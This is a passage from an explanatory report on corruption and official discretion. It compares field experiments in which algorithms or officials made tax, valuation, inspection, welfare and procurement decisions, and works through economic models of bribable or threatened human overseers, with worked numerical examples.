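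Unusually frequent pairings of officials and clients can also reveal favours, as they did in Madagascar's customs, but some have honest causes. *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026) reports an experiment at Peru's environmental enforcement agency in which an algorithm replaced managers in assigning cases to analysts. The share of cases finished on time fell by 5 percentage points, apparently because the managers had been matching cases with suitable analysts. An auditor should check whether frequent pairings produce better results or only more lenient ones.

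The dates of overrides are harder to interpret. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) found that St. Louis caseworkers who placed homeless people in housing made the most overrides on Mondays, early in the financial year and when places had just become free. Staff rotas and vacancies could explain all of this. Honest errors also cluster around certain dates. Loan officers are more likely to misread information about a borrower before weekends and around national holidays, according to MIT Sloan.

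The timing of a decision is more telling when the date matters to the official but not to the case. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that bail judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then soon returned to their earlier behaviour. Misconduct hardly changed. Since the defendants had not become more dangerous before the vote, the judges were probably responding to pressure.

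A similar check is to look at what happens when an official is absent. If a firm wins overrides only when that official is on duty, and not when colleagues handle the same kind of case, the firm's merits are unlikely to be the reason.

### What an override log must contain

Many agencies would be unable to run any of these tests, because they keep only the final decision. A useful log needs the following:

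- **The system's own result.** This includes the score before the change and the version of the software and rules that produced it. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, proposes that US agencies keep a file on each AI system with its purpose, tests, monitoring and versions. Without the version, an auditor cannot tell whether the officials changed their behaviour or the software changed its advice.
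- **The people and the time.** The log should name the official who made the override and anyone who requested or approved it, and record how the case reached that official.
- **The reason and the evidence.** The official should enter both before anyone knows the outcome. "Marking error" is of little use without the number of the question and the corrected answer.
- **Who gained and who lost.** Auditors need identifiers that they can match with company owners, political donors and officials' relatives.
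- **The cases nobody changed.** These supply the similar cases for the outcome test. They should include refused requests for an override, since an official can also sell a refusal.
- **Offers and withdrawals.** As the hiring study found, a second choice looks like an override if the log omits the first choice's refusal.
- **What happened later.** Somebody outside the official's control should supply this, for rejected cases as well where possible.

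Officials must not be able to edit the log that records their decisions. Even a complete log will rarely be enough to identify a culprit, because most officials make too few overrides for statistics to show whether they were favours. But an investigator can use the log to choose which twenty files to read first.

### Why a low override rate proves little

Checking that overrides are rare cannot replace this work. An official who decides 1,000 cases a year and takes bribes to override the system in five of them has an override rate of 0.5%, but those five may be the most valuable contracts of the year.

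A low override rate doesn't show that officials are paying attention either. *Risk Assessment as Policy* examines a tool that advised US immigration officers on whether to detain people. In June 2017 the tool stopped recommending release. The article reports that recommendations to detain became much more common, but officers became only slightly more likely to override each one, and supervisors became more likely to reverse officers' decisions to release. Officers who were weighing each case independently would probably have disagreed with the tool far more often after the change.

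Officials also agree with a system because agreeing protects them from blame. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright found that recommending leniency raised lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. This is probably because judges expect less blame for a mistake if they were following advice. To learn whether officials are checking anything, an agency has to take a random sample of the cases they didn't override and have someone else decide them from scratch.

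A limit on the number of overrides would not solve the problem. Pokharel and colleagues work out that a well-meaning official with a limited supply should override only if the benefit now exceeds the expected benefit of saving the override for a later case. With one override left and two cases to go, for example, the official should use it on the first only if the gain exceeds the expected gain from the second. A corrupt official can apply the same rule to bribes and save the override for whoever pays most. The limit would then raise the price of a favour, and an honest official who had run out of overrides would have to let the next error stand.

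## What is lost when nobody can depart from the rule

The more officials know that isn't in the data, the more a government loses by abolishing overrides. Researchers have measured parts of this loss in countries where bribery is a real risk.

### Choosing which firms to audit

Until 2017, tax inspectors in Senegal chose all the firms they audited. They tended to skip firms with low sales or a recent audit, but they followed no formula. An inspector with this much freedom can spare a friend's firm, or threaten a firm with an audit to get a bribe. *How to target enforcement at scale* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment with full audits, in which a team of inspectors visits the firm. Inspectors chose half of the firms for these audits, and the other half came from a ranking by risk score.

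The score combined two warning signs, discrepancies and anomalies. A discrepancy is a conflict between a firm's declaration and someone else's records, as when a firm declares less in sales than the state alone has paid it. An anomaly is a difference from similar firms, such as an unusually low profit margin. Discrepancies counted for more, because a low margin may only mean a bad year. The researchers added up each firm's points over four years and selected the firms with the highest totals in each tax centre.

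Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues (2025) report in *Algorithms and Bureaucrats* that tax audits selected by an algorithm's ranking detected 47% less evasion than those inspectors chose, and were less cost-effective. Inspectors were also 17 percentage points less likely to carry out the audits from the ranking.

The size of the gap in evasion is uncertain. The preliminary 2022 paper found similar amounts under both methods, and Bachas and colleagues put the gap at 89% before revising it to 47%. No version shows that the score found clearly more evasion overall. Part of the gap may reflect effort, since inspectors could see which cases the score had selected and may have worked harder on those they had proposed themselves. Hiding the origin of each case would have made the test fairer, but inspectors would have recognised the firms they had proposed.

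Bachas and colleagues attribute the result to the inspectors' expertise, the difficulty of the task and the limits of the data. Records from customs, state buyers or trading partners existed for only about 28% of taxpayers. For the rest, the score relied on what firms reported about themselves. In the preliminary results, the score was more likely than the inspectors to identify evasion where outside records existed, and less likely where they did not.

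Inspectors also picked firms whose declared sales were about 50% higher, whereas the score treated low declared sales as suspicious. A firm that declares little may be hiding income or may be small, and an inspector who has seen its warehouse can often tell which. The researchers estimate that even a score built with machine learning would have raised detected evasion only moderately.

Taking the choice away from inspectors did not reduce corruption either. Bachas, Brockmeyer and Sarr (2019), in *Audit Selection Under Weak Fiscal Capacity*, planned to measure corruption by asking taxpayers about bribes, gifts and attempts at collusion. Firms may not admit to paying bribes, so the survey could have missed a small fall. But the result makes sense, because the score only determined which firms to visit. The visiting inspector still decided what to report and could take a bribe for that decision,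 as before.

Formulas sometimes outperform inspectors. The International Growth Centre's *Intelligent taxation and AI* describes a study of Italian tax audits in which replacing the least productive tenth of them with cases chosen by a trained algorithm raised detected evasion by 38%.

### Valuing homes in Dakar

A formula also beat officials in Senegal itself at a different task, estimating the rental value of homes in Dakar for the tax administration. Field officials had always judged these values on the spot. *Discretion versus algorithms* (Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr, 2026) reports an experiment on more than 41,600 properties in 94 neighbourhoods. Officials set the values in half the neighbourhoods, and in the other half a formula calculated them from satellite images and features that officials had recorded. The researchers also tried a formula that used no information from officials.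 Professional assessors separately valued 2,289 of the properties as a benchmark for all three methods.

The formula that used the officials' notes cut the gap between the tax roll and market value by 45% compared with the officials' judgement. The formula without the notes cut it by 56%, because officials had entered some features wrongly. The officials undervalued expensive homes the most, so the effective tax rate was 1.7% for the most expensive fifth of properties and 3.8% for the cheapest fifth.

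Knebelmann and colleagues found that officials undervalued rich owners' properties mostly from lack of knowledge, rather than because of bribery. The officials undervalued expensive properties in the same way when the researchers showed them photographs, with no owner present who could bribe them.

The formulas did well here because the researchers calibrated them on 4,916 professional valuations. Nobody had a similar list of how much tax each Senegalese firm had evaded. The inspectors in the audit experiment were also highly skilled, whereas a field official in Dakar has little chance to learn house prices because most rental agreements are informal.

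Officials still did better than the formula on the cheapest fifth of properties, which they were less likely to overvalue. A government that wants to protect poor owners could therefore let officials value these homes and use the formula for the rest. The tax on a cheap home is small, so its owner has little reason to bribe an official. But the formula would have to determine which homes count as cheap, or an official could take a bribe to classify a villa as one of them.

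### Where to send pollution inspectors

Officials can choose well even when they know rather little. In the Indian state of Gujarat, the pollution regulator normally decides which plants its inspectors visit. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) worked with the regulator on an experiment in a sample of 960 plants. They doubled the inspection rate for some plants and assigned the extra visits at random.

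These plants complied only slightly more. In an earlier version of the study, Duflo and colleagues report that the regulator was more than twice as likely to cite them for a violation, but no more likely to find extreme polluters among them, meaning plants emitting at five times the legal standard. The regulator largely reserved costly penalties for extreme polluters, so an extra visit gave most of the other plants little reason to clean up.

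The regulator targeted the inspections it assigned itself. Half the plants received less than one inspection a year, while those it expected to be the dirtiest could receive ten. Duflo and colleagues built a mathematical model of how the plants and the regulator respond to each other and used it to simulate other ways of assigning visits. In the simulations, inspections that the regulator assigned reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. The exact figure depends on the model, but the weak effect of the random visits in the field also suggests that targeted inspections work better.

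Duflo and colleagues also found that the regulator had poor information about pollution, but even poor information could have been enough for it to succeed. Suppose that 5 of 100 plants are extreme polluters and inspectors have time for 20 visits. If they choose plants at random, they will reach one of the five on average. If they can rule out 67 plants and choose at random among the other 33, they will reach about three.

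This result does not weaken the case for the lottery in Toamasina, which assigned inspectors to shipments. The lottery in Gujarat determined which factories were visited. A regulator can use its best information to choose factories and still assign inspectors to them by lottery.

An inspection agency should make some of its visits at random, because an official who chooses the targets can take a bribe to leave a factory off the list. Bachas and colleagues cite an older account of British tax audits in which officials chose 55% of cases, a risk score selected 35% and the remaining 10% were random. The random cases show how much evasion the other two methods miss.

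### Fingerprints and food rations

A mistake in a food programme can leave a family hungry, while a badly chosen audit costs the state money. India distributes subsidised grain through local shops, where a dishonest dealer can record sales to people who never came and sell their grain on the open market. The state of Jharkhand tried to prevent this with biometric identity checks, such as fingerprint scans.

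Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2025), in *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs*, studied these reforms through randomised and natural experiments. Corruption fell, but between 1.5 and 2 million people who were entitled to benefits lost access at some point during the reforms. Some may have lost it only briefly, and others for reasons besides a failed fingerprint, but the reforms still harmed many people who had stolen nothing.

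A hypothetical shop shows the trade-off and how it changes when someone can make exceptions. The shop has 100 registered households, of which 90 are real and 10 exist only on paper. The fingerprint reader fails for 5 of the real households, perhaps because manual work has worn down their members' fingertips.

| Rule at the shop | Real households that leave without grain | Rations a dishonest dealer can steal |
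|---|---|---|
| No fingerprint needed | 0 | 10 |
| Fingerprint needed, no exceptions | 5 | 0 |
| Fingerprint needed, but the dealer may enter a sale by hand | 0 with an honest dealer, 5 or more with a dishonest one | 15 or more |

If the dealer is honest, the manual exception solves the problem. A dishonest dealer can use it to enter sales to the ten households that don't exist. The dealer can also send away the five whose fingerprints failed, enter their sales by hand and keep their grain, and may convince other customers that the machine has rejected them too. A badly designed exception can therefore bring back the theft without feeding the people it was meant for.

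The power to make exceptions should go to somebody who cannot profit from the grain, such as a local teacher. That person must be able to grant an exception the same day, since a family cannot wait months for an appeal. The food department could then phone a sample of the households with manual entries and ask whether they received their grain. It could also compare the share of manual entries at each shop. If readers usually fail for about 5% of customers, the department should visit a shop where 15% of entries are manual.

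Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar have studied biometric checks in Indian welfare programmes for more than a decade. When Muralidharan and colleagues drew up five recommendations for governments, they put safeguards first.

### Auditors who made purchases dearer

In the Pakistani province of Punjab, requiring a second official to approve each purchase as a protection against corruption turned out to be expensive. Each government office there has a purchasing officer who buys goods such as paper and cleaning products. The seller gets paid only after an auditor from the Accountant General's office, an independent federal agency, has approved the paperwork.

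An auditor can always delay approval by asking for another document. Sellers who expect to wait for their money charge more, and an officer whose purchases are still unapproved at the end of the financial year can lose the budget. An auditor can cause these delays to extract a bribe, or through laziness. The officers had learned to put the paperwork first. In a survey, they were much more likely to name incomplete documents than overpaying as a severe obstacle to their careers.

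In *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations*, Bandiera, Best and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned about 600 purchasing officers to four groups. The first group received more autonomy. They could spend about $1,000 in cash without prior approval, and for other purchases the auditor could demand only the documents on a fixed list. The second group competed for bonuses of half a month's to two months' salary, which a committee awarded based on value for money. The third group received both the autonomy and the chance to earn a bonus, and the fourth received neither.

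The researchers compared prices for more than 21,000 purchases of 25 standard goods, adjusting for quantity and the exact variety of each item. Autonomy reduced prices by 9% with no loss of quality. Prices were 3% lower with bonuses alone, a difference that could be due to chance.

Both effects depended on the auditor. The researchers classified auditors by the share of purchases they approved only at the very end of the financial year.

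| | Prompt auditor | Auditor who delays many approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of autonomy on prices | None | Up to 20% lower |
| Effect of bonuses on prices | 6% lower | None |

A bonus encourages an officer to look for a better price, but that achieves little if the auditor's delays keep the price high. Autonomy helps only where the auditor was causing delays, because it works by removing them.

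Bandiera and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which officers and auditors are each good or bad, where "bad" can mean corrupt or merely lazy. To illustrate, they set the lowest possible price of an item at 100 and assume the following prices for each combination of officer and auditor.

| | Good officer | Bad officer |
|---|---|---|
| No prior approval | 100 | 123 |
| Good auditor must approve | 100 | 113 |
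| Bad auditor must approve | 135 | 138 |

A good auditor restrains a bad officer, but a bad auditor raises the price whoever the officer is. Suppose that half the officers are bad and that q is the share of auditors who are bad. The average price with prior approval is then

½ × (100 + 35q) + ½ × (113 + 25q) = 106.5 + 30q

and without it ½ × 100 + ½ × 123 = 111.5. The two are equal when q is one-sixth. Prior approval therefore saves money only if fewer than one auditor in six is bad, although half the officers are. Even if every officer were bad, it would save money only as long as fewer than 40% of the auditors were.

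These thresholds come from assumed prices, so they are not precise estimates for Punjab. But under the model's assumptions, auditors who are only as good as the officers never lower the average price, whatever the exact numbers. When officers and auditors are both sometimes bad, an extra approval gives a second person the chance to demand a bribe or cause a delay.

The officers in the experiment were still supervised in several ways. Auditors checked their cash purchases after the end of the year, as usual. Offices in all four groups also had to enter their purchases in an online system, and the researchers visited some offices at random to check the entries. An officer who overpaid for paper could expect somebody to notice. The result might not hold for a bridge, which has no standard price, or in an office where nobody compares prices.

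VoxDev's *Autonomy* recommends combining more autonomy with rigorous audits after the purchase. These audits can still expose an inflated price, but the auditor can no longer hold up the payment to get a bribe.

### When discretion is worth the risk

Discretion is most useful where the data leave out much of what matters. A good test is whether anyone has a reliable set of right answers for building and checking a rule. An official who adjusts exam marks can do little except correct the answer key, but there is no such key for deciding which firm is hiding income or what a court's servers should be able to do.

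Discretion also helps more when cases differ in ways that nobody writing a rule could list in advance. Public works projects differ in this way, which may be one reason Italy's negotiated contracts had fewer delays. The case for letting an official treat one applicant differently is weak when all applicants sit the same multiple-choice test, because their cases don't vary in this way.

A government should accept some abuse of discretion to prevent mistakes that do serious, irreversible harm. It can limit the abuse by letting officials make exceptions only in the recipient's favor. An official who may grant a ration that the machine has refused, but may not refuse one that it has granted, can still demand money for help. But the official cannot credibly threaten to withhold a ration from a family whose fingerprint works.

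Officials' aims also matter, and they are the hardest condition to judge from outside. Bandiera and colleagues cite research across countries in which strict procurement laws improved results in most poor countries and harmed them in richer ones. This fits the idea that rules help most where officials are least trustworthy. But Punjab shows that distrust of officials is not enough to justify strict rules, because the people who enforce them may be no better. A government that takes a decision away from a purchasing officer should compare that officer with the actual auditor who will get the power, not with an ideal one.

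These conditions can conflict. Poor data make an experienced official more valuable, but they also make a dishonest one harder to catch. Since nobody knows how much tax Senegal's firms evade, nobody can easily show that an inspector left a guilty firm off the audit list. A tax administration could let inspectors choose most of the audits and have a separate team audit a small random sample of the firms they passed over. If the firms an inspector passed over evaded as much as the chosen ones, the administration would have reason to review that inspector's choices. Over the years, the random audits would also supply data for a better formula.

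## The economics of an overseer who can be bribed or threatened

Economists usually study corrupt overseers with a model that Jean Tirole published in 1986. In the model, a principal, such as a government, wants an agent, such as a building firm or a taxpayer, to follow the rules. The principal cannot watch the agent closely, so it sends a supervisor, who is the overseer.

*Bribery vs. extortion* (Khalil, Lawarrée and Yun, 2008) explains what Tirole's supervisor can and cannot do. The supervisor finds either solid evidence or nothing conclusive, and can hide evidence but not forge it, just as a police officer can ignore a drunk driver's blood sample but cannot turn a sober driver's sample into a drunk one. Evidence against the agent costs the agent money, so the agent may pay the supervisor to hide it. The supervisor then tells the principal that the search found nothing, which is the same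 report an honest supervisor would give after finding nothing.

### When an honest report pays

An inspector discovers that a building firm has used steel that is too thin. If she reports it, the firm will have to spend $10,000 on repairs. She receives a reward, *s*, for the report, perhaps as a bonus or a better chance of promotion. If she takes a bribe, *B*, and keeps quiet, there is a chance, *p*, that someone discovers the deal and she pays a penalty, *F*. Honesty therefore pays if

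s ≥ B − pF.

The firm will not spend more on a bribe than it gains from her silence, *G*, which is $10,000 here. Some of that money never reaches her. A middleman may take a cut, hiding the payment costs money, and the firm cannot sue an inspector who takes the bribe and reports the steel anyway. If *k* is the share that survives all this, the most she can receive is *kG*. Honest reporting pays, whatever the firm offers, if

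s + pF ≥ kG.

Suppose the reward is $1,000, the chance of detection is 10%, the penalty is $20,000 and the surviving share is 60%. The left side of the condition is then $3,000, the reward plus an expected penalty of $2,000. The right side is $6,000, so the condition fails. Any bribe that leaves the inspector with between $3,000 and $6,000 makes both her and the firm better off.

| Change | s + pF | kG |
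|---|---|---|
| None | $3,000 | $6,000 |
| Raise the reward to $4,000 | $6,000 | $6,000 |
| Raise the chance of detection to 25% | $6,000 | $6,000 |
| Raise the penalty to $50,000 | $6,000 | $6,000 |
| Make bribes harder to hide, so that only 30% survives | $3,000 | $3,000 |

The agency pays the reward for every honest report, whereas a penalty costs it little if it never has to impose one. But an inspector who owns $20,000 cannot pay a $50,000 penalty. The agent's gain also varies from case to case while an inspector's salary stays fixed. In Toamasina, the tax due on a single shipment could exceed an inspector's yearly salary. A safeguard strong enough for an average case can therefore fail in the few cases with the most at stake.

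### A job worth keeping

For many officials the main penalty is losing the job, so its size depends on how good the job is. The classic argument for paying enforcers well comes from Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*. The economist Benjamin Olken derives the wage they need in his MIT lecture *Corruption Lecture 2*. An official earns *w* and could earn *v* elsewhere. If she takes a bribe *b* and someone detects it, she ends up with only *v*. Otherwise she has *w* + *b*. She is indifferent between honesty and corruption when

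w = pv + (1 − p)(w + b), which gives w − v = b × (1 − p) ÷ p.

To deter a $5,000 bribe, the overseer's job must be worth $5,000 more than the alternative if the chance of detection is 50%, $45,000 more if it is 10%, and $245,000 more if it is 2%. (This is the honesty condition again, with no reward, the lost pay as the penalty, and 1 − *p* as the share of the bribe the overseer expects to keep.) Good pay therefore complements detection but cannot replace it. The customs inspectors in Madagascar were well paid but had little fear of punishment.

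The extra pay can be spread over a career. An official with ten years left in the job could lose $4,500 a year, or $45,000 in all, but one about to retire has almost nothing to lose. A large final pension that dishonest officials forfeit would give those near retirement a reason to stay honest.

Becker and Stigler proposed recovering the cost of high wages by charging recruits an entrance fee, according to *Becker Stigler (1974)* (2016), a study note on their paper. In theory, recruits would pay because an honest career would earn the money back. But the fee would shut out able people without savings, and recruits who borrowed to pay it would be under pressure to find money quickly. It would also look uncomfortably like the payments that head teachers allegedly collected in Langkat.

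There is good evidence that officials respond to money and risk. In their review, *Corruption in Developing Countries*, Olken and Pande (2012) found that corruption responds to incentives, but that reforms often become less effective as officials find other ways to make money.

### Heavier fines and a second auditor

Raising the firm's penalty, unlike raising the inspector's, can make bribery harder to prevent. If the firm has to pay a $10,000 fine on top of its $10,000 repairs, the inspector's silence is worth twice as much to the firm. The largest bribe she can receive rises from $6,000 to $12,000, and the reward she needs rises from $4,000 to $10,000. Kofman and Lawarree (1993), in *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency*, found this effect in a model of shareholders, a manager and an auditor. They concluded that the harshest possible deterrence is not desirable, even if auditing costs nothing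 and punishment is unlimited. A light penalty doesn't solve the problem either, because auditors in their model are useful only if they have good information and the manager has a lot to lose.

Kofman and Lawarree also distinguish internal auditors, who cost nothing but may collude, from external auditors, who are expensive but do not collude. An agency could use external auditors sparingly. If an honest outsider rechecks a random quarter of the buildings and always finds the thin steel, the inspector's chance of being caught rises to at least 25%, which is enough in the example. The recheck also makes her silence worth less to the firm, which may have to repair the building anyway.

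This works so well because the model assumes that the external auditor is honest. But outside auditors can also have reasons to please the people they audit, for instance if the firm chooses and pays them. The agency then has two overseers who could be bribed, and has to work out how much harder it is to bribe both than to bribe one.

### Three reviewers and one boss

The inspector in the example wants at least $3,000 for her silence. Since only 60% of a bribe reaches her, the firm must spend $5,000 to give her that much. If three inspectors examine the building separately and any one of them can expose the fault, the firm has to bribe all three for $15,000, which is more than the $10,000 it would save. If the agency acts only on a majority report, the firm needs to bribe only two, for $10,000.

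The gain depends on the inspectors not colluding. Each one wants $3,000, of which $2,000 reflects the risk of detection. If the people most likely to expose an inspector are the other two, an agreement among the three removes that risk, and each may settle for $1,000. The firm can then give them the $3,000 total by spending $5,000, so bribing all three costs no more than bribing one who works alone.

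Random assignment makes a corrupt inspector harder to reach. Suppose an agency has 20 inspectors, four of whom will always hide a fault for money and the others never will.

| How the firm gets its inspectors | Chance that nobody reports the fault |
|---|---|
| It chooses one | 100% |
| The agency draws one by lot | 20% |
| The agency draws three by lot, and they work independently | 0.35% |
| The agency draws three by lot, but one boss can silence them all, and there is a 20% chance that the boss is corrupt | About 20% |

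If 4 of 20 inspectors are corrupt, the chance that three chosen at random are all corrupt is 4/20 × 3/19 × 2/18, or about 0.35%. A shared boss raises the risk almost to that of a single inspector, because a firm that bribes the boss doesn't need to bribe anyone else. The boss doesn't have to share the bribe and can instead threaten all the inspectors, since they depend on the same person for promotion. Reviewers from different institutions are therefore a better safeguard than the same number from one institution.

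A lottery also makes it harder to pay an inspector in advance not to look. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, add such deals to Tirole's model and find that the principal can ignore them if supervision is likely to produce information cheaply. Where inspection is slow or difficult, an inspector can skip the work, leaving no hidden evidence for an auditor to find. The firm can still approach the inspector after a fair draw, so the agency should keep the time between the draw and the inspection short.

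Adding reviewers helps when each of them can expose a fault, but it can do harm when each must approve a decision before it takes effect, as the auditors in Punjab had to.

### Rewards that turn into extortion

A reward for reporting makes bribes less attractive, but it can also make false accusations profitable. In Khalil and colleagues' comparison of traffic offences, a reward for catching drunk drivers is fairly safe if a blood test has to support the charge. A reward for catching drivers who run red lights is more dangerous, because a corrupt officer can claim that a careful driver ran one.

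In economics, bribery is when an overseer takes money to misreport in the agent's favour, and extortion is when the overseer gets money by threatening to misreport against the agent. If the agent refuses to pay and the overseer carries out the threat, that is framing. *Extortion*, from the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime, explains that the legal distinction between bribery and extortion varies between jurisdictions and that one person can often be guilty of both. The economic distinction depends on whether the false report helps or hurts the agent, which also determines how corruption affects the agent's behaviour.

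With invented amounts, the effect on drivers looks like this.

| Officer | Driver who ran the light pays | Driver who stopped pays | Extra cost of running the light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | $200 fine | $0 | $200 |
| Takes bribes | $120 bribe | $0 | $120 |
| Takes bribes and extorts the innocent | $120 bribe | $120 | $0 |

A bribe still works as a small, unofficial fine, but extortion removes the reason to obey the law, because a driver who obeys it pays as much as one who doesn't. Khalil and colleagues therefore conclude that a principal should never tolerate extortion, but may do better to tolerate some bribery than to offer rewards that encourage extortion.

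In the formal argument, an employer sends a supervisor to find out whether a worker who got a poor result was lazy or unlucky. The supervisor can forge evidence only with the worker's help. To stop the two from inventing proof of hard work, the employer has to reward the supervisor for reporting that she found nothing conclusive. But a supervisor who has found real proof of hard work can then threaten to hide it and collect that reward unless the worker pays her. The employer may therefore prefer to offer a smaller reward, which weakens this threat, and tolerate a little bribery.

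In their analysis, extortion matters less when the evidence is hard to manipulate and when the agent can easily walk away. A camera at the traffic light helps because neither the officer nor the driver can change what it recorded. Walking away is difficult for a firm that has just won a contract and hired staff for it, as in the alleged extortion over the Ukrainian drone tender.

The conclusion about tolerating bribery is weaker when a bribe endangers other people. It may be tolerable for a driver to pay a $120 bribe instead of a $200 fine, but when an inspector takes money to overlook steel that is too thin, the people inside the building bear the risk. The model also leaves out any harm that bribery does to trust in the police. Its more useful lesson is that an agency should not pay for accusations it cannot check, since a rise in reports may come from people framing the innocent.

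### Keeping the overseer's pay secret

An agent who wants to bribe an overseer has to decide how much to offer. *Making Corruption Harder* (Ortner and Chassang, 2017) proposes making that decision harder by varying incentives across overseers and keeping them secret.

In the building example, suppose the firm saves $4,000 by using thin steel and faces $10,000 in repairs if the inspector reports it. The agency catches 10% of false reports, and an inspector who is caught loses her year-end bonus. Once the firm has cheated, it would pay up to $10,000 for her silence, but the agency only has to raise the price of a bribe to $4,000 to make the thin steel unprofitable, because that is all the firm saves by using it. If every inspector gets the same known bonus, each bonus must be $40,000, since a 10% chance of losing $40,000 is an expected loss of $4,000.

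Now the agency gives the $40,000 bonus to 40% of the inspectors and nothing to the rest, and the firm cannot tell which inspectors get it. A tiny bribe is enough for the 60% without a bonus, but the others report the firm, which costs it an expected 40% × $10,000 = $4,000. A bribe of just over $4,000 is enough for everyone but costs more than the firm saved. Neither offer makes the thin steel profitable, and the average bonus falls from $40,000 to $16,000. With a finer spread of bonuses, Ortner and Chassang's formula lowers the average to about $9,400. Ortner and Chassang find that secret pay saves more than half the cost whenever the penalty is at least twice the gain from the offence.

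Undercover police work has a similar effect. Ortner and Chassang cite Operation Ampscam in New York, in which officers posed as electrical inspectors and arrested contractors who offered bribes to get poor work approved. Other contractors in the city then had to wonder whether the next inspector was a police officer.

The scheme fails if inspectors can prove what they earn, for instance by showing a payslip. A payroll clerk could also sell the list of their pay, much as the IT staff in Toamasina could sell a choice of inspector.

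Secret differences in bonuses can even help the briber when overseers already differ in how much they dislike taking bribes. Suppose that 1% of inspectors would accept $2,000 if they had nothing to lose, 10% would accept $4,000 and 40% would accept $6,000. If the risk of losing a bonus costs every inspector $2,000, a $6,000 bribe is worth $4,000 to them, and 10% take it. If instead half have no bonus and the risk costs the other half $4,000, then 40% of the first group and 1% of the second take the bribe. That is about 20% of all inspectors, or about twice as many as before.

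An agency will rarely know which situation it is in, but Ortner and Chassang show how it can find out from its own reports. It could keep most inspectors on a $20,000 bonus and secretly assign a few, at random, to $0 or $40,000. If 6% of inspectors on $20,000 report an offence, compared with 4% of those on $0 and 12% of those on $40,000, the last two groups average 8%. Since this is above 6%, spreading the bonuses a little more should reduce crime.

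The agency has to compare inspectors who face the same firms at the same time. Comparing total reports before and after a reform can mislead, because fewer reports may mean fewer offences or more successful bribes.

### What a threat changes

Tirole's overseer only has to resist money. If someone also threatens her with harm for reporting, and the expected harm is *T*, silence gives her up to *kG* and spares her *T* as well. The condition becomes

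s + pF ≥ kG + T.

This extension is an illustration rather than a result from Tirole's paper, and it puts a money value on harms that people do not really weigh in money. It still helps explain why good pay may protect an overseer from bribes but not from threats. Once the agency has raised the inspector's reward to $4,000, both sides of the original condition equal $6,000. A threat worth $5,000 raises the right side to $11,000. Pay can offset the threat only by increasing what she would lose on dismissal. With a 10% chance of detection, that loss would have to rise from $20,000 to $70,000. It would have to be $520,000 to offset a threat worth $50,000.

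The threat also makes bribes cheaper. The inspector would have refused any bribe below $6,000, but if the firm also threatens her with a $5,000 loss, just over $1,000 is enough. If the threatened loss is more than $6,000, the firm doesn't need to pay her at all. A threat that works costs whoever makes it very little, because they don't have to carry it out.

In *Plata o Plomo?*, Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella (2006) model groups that use both bribes and threats. (The title is Spanish for "silver or lead", meaning money or a bullet.) They argue that threats make public office less rewarding and so discourage able people from entering it. An agency that fails to protect its overseers may therefore attract weaker candidates as well as frighten its staff.

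Better pay can even attract threats. Italian mayors and other municipal executives earn 28.6% more in towns with over 5,000 residents. The economists Massimo Pulejo and Pablo Querubín compared towns just above and below this threshold, using records of 2,464 criminal attacks on public officials from 2014 to 2020. The better-paid executives ran less corrupt procurement but were 6.3 percentage points more likely to be attacked, according to the American Economic Association's *Curbing the influence of criminals on public officials* (2026). Criminal groups apparently turned to violence when bribes stopped working.

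The towns on either side of the line should be alike in most other ways, so the comparison is fairly convincing. Pulejo and Querubín (2025), in *Plata y Plomo*, add that the effects came from officials changing their behaviour rather than from better candidates, and that they faded after three years. Attacks are an imperfect measure of threats, though, because an official who gives in at once may never be attacked.

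Agencies can also make threats riskier for those who use them. Lessing (2017), in *Bribes and bullets*, argues that Latin American drug cartels use threats and bribes together when they negotiate with officials. A crackdown raises the bribes that officials can demand, and cartels use violence to lower them again when corruption is widespread and violence brings little extra punishment. When police in Brazil began to punish cartels more severely for using violence, the cartels became less violent. Mexico fought all cartels "without distinctions", which gave them less reason to hold back. An overseer's agency could similarly ensure that a firm loses more by threatening her than it would from an honest report, for example by excluding the firm from all public contracts.

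### Hiding who reported

A threat against a whistleblower works best when the person making it can tell who spoke. Many agencies promise to keep reports confidential, but how they act on a report can still identify its source. If an anti-corruption office investigates every official whom an employee accuses and nobody else, an official under investigation knows somebody talked. If only one employee knew about the bribes, the official also knows who it was.

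Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2014), in *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing*, suggest that an oversight office should investigate some officials whom nobody has accused, and may also have to leave some accusations uninvestigated. An investigation then no longer proves that an employee made a report. The published version, *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (2019), also argues that an authority too responsive to reports stops people from sending them.

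In one example from the 2014 paper, a corrupt official gains 5 units from corruption and loses 10 if investigated. The official also loses 20 units for every unit of harm inflicted in punishing the employee. With these payoffs, the office does best to investigate 50% of the officials who are accused and about 5% of those who are not.

A corrupt official who lets the employee report the corruption has a 50% chance of losing 10, which cancels the gain of 5. The official could instead threaten the employee into silence, but would still be investigated about 5% of the time. To keep the threat credible, the official would have to carry it out whenever an investigation occurred, even though the employee had said nothing, and would lose about 87 by doing so. The investigation itself brings the loss to 97 about 5% of the time, which again cancels the gain. If the office had investigated only accused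 officials, the official would have lost nothing by making the threat, because a silent employee would never have triggered an investigation.

The example assumes that the official must decide on the threat in advance and stick to it. A real official might investigate privately, or forgive an employee who seems loyal. Chassang and Padró i Miquel allow for leaks from the investigating office in their general model, and still find that people stay silent when investigations depend too heavily on reports.

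The policy has drawbacks. Investigators spend time on honest officials, who may resent it, and officials have less reason to be honest if honesty does not protect them from investigation. The office also has to ignore half the accusations it receives, which would be hard to explain to a victim. Chassang and Padró i Miquel suggest adding the randomness when the office collects the answers. A survey device could change some answers at random before anyone reads them, so even the investigators would not know which accusations people had actually made.

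The same cover lets a malicious employee accuse an honest boss with little fear of exposure, so an accusation should lead to a search for evidence before any punishment.

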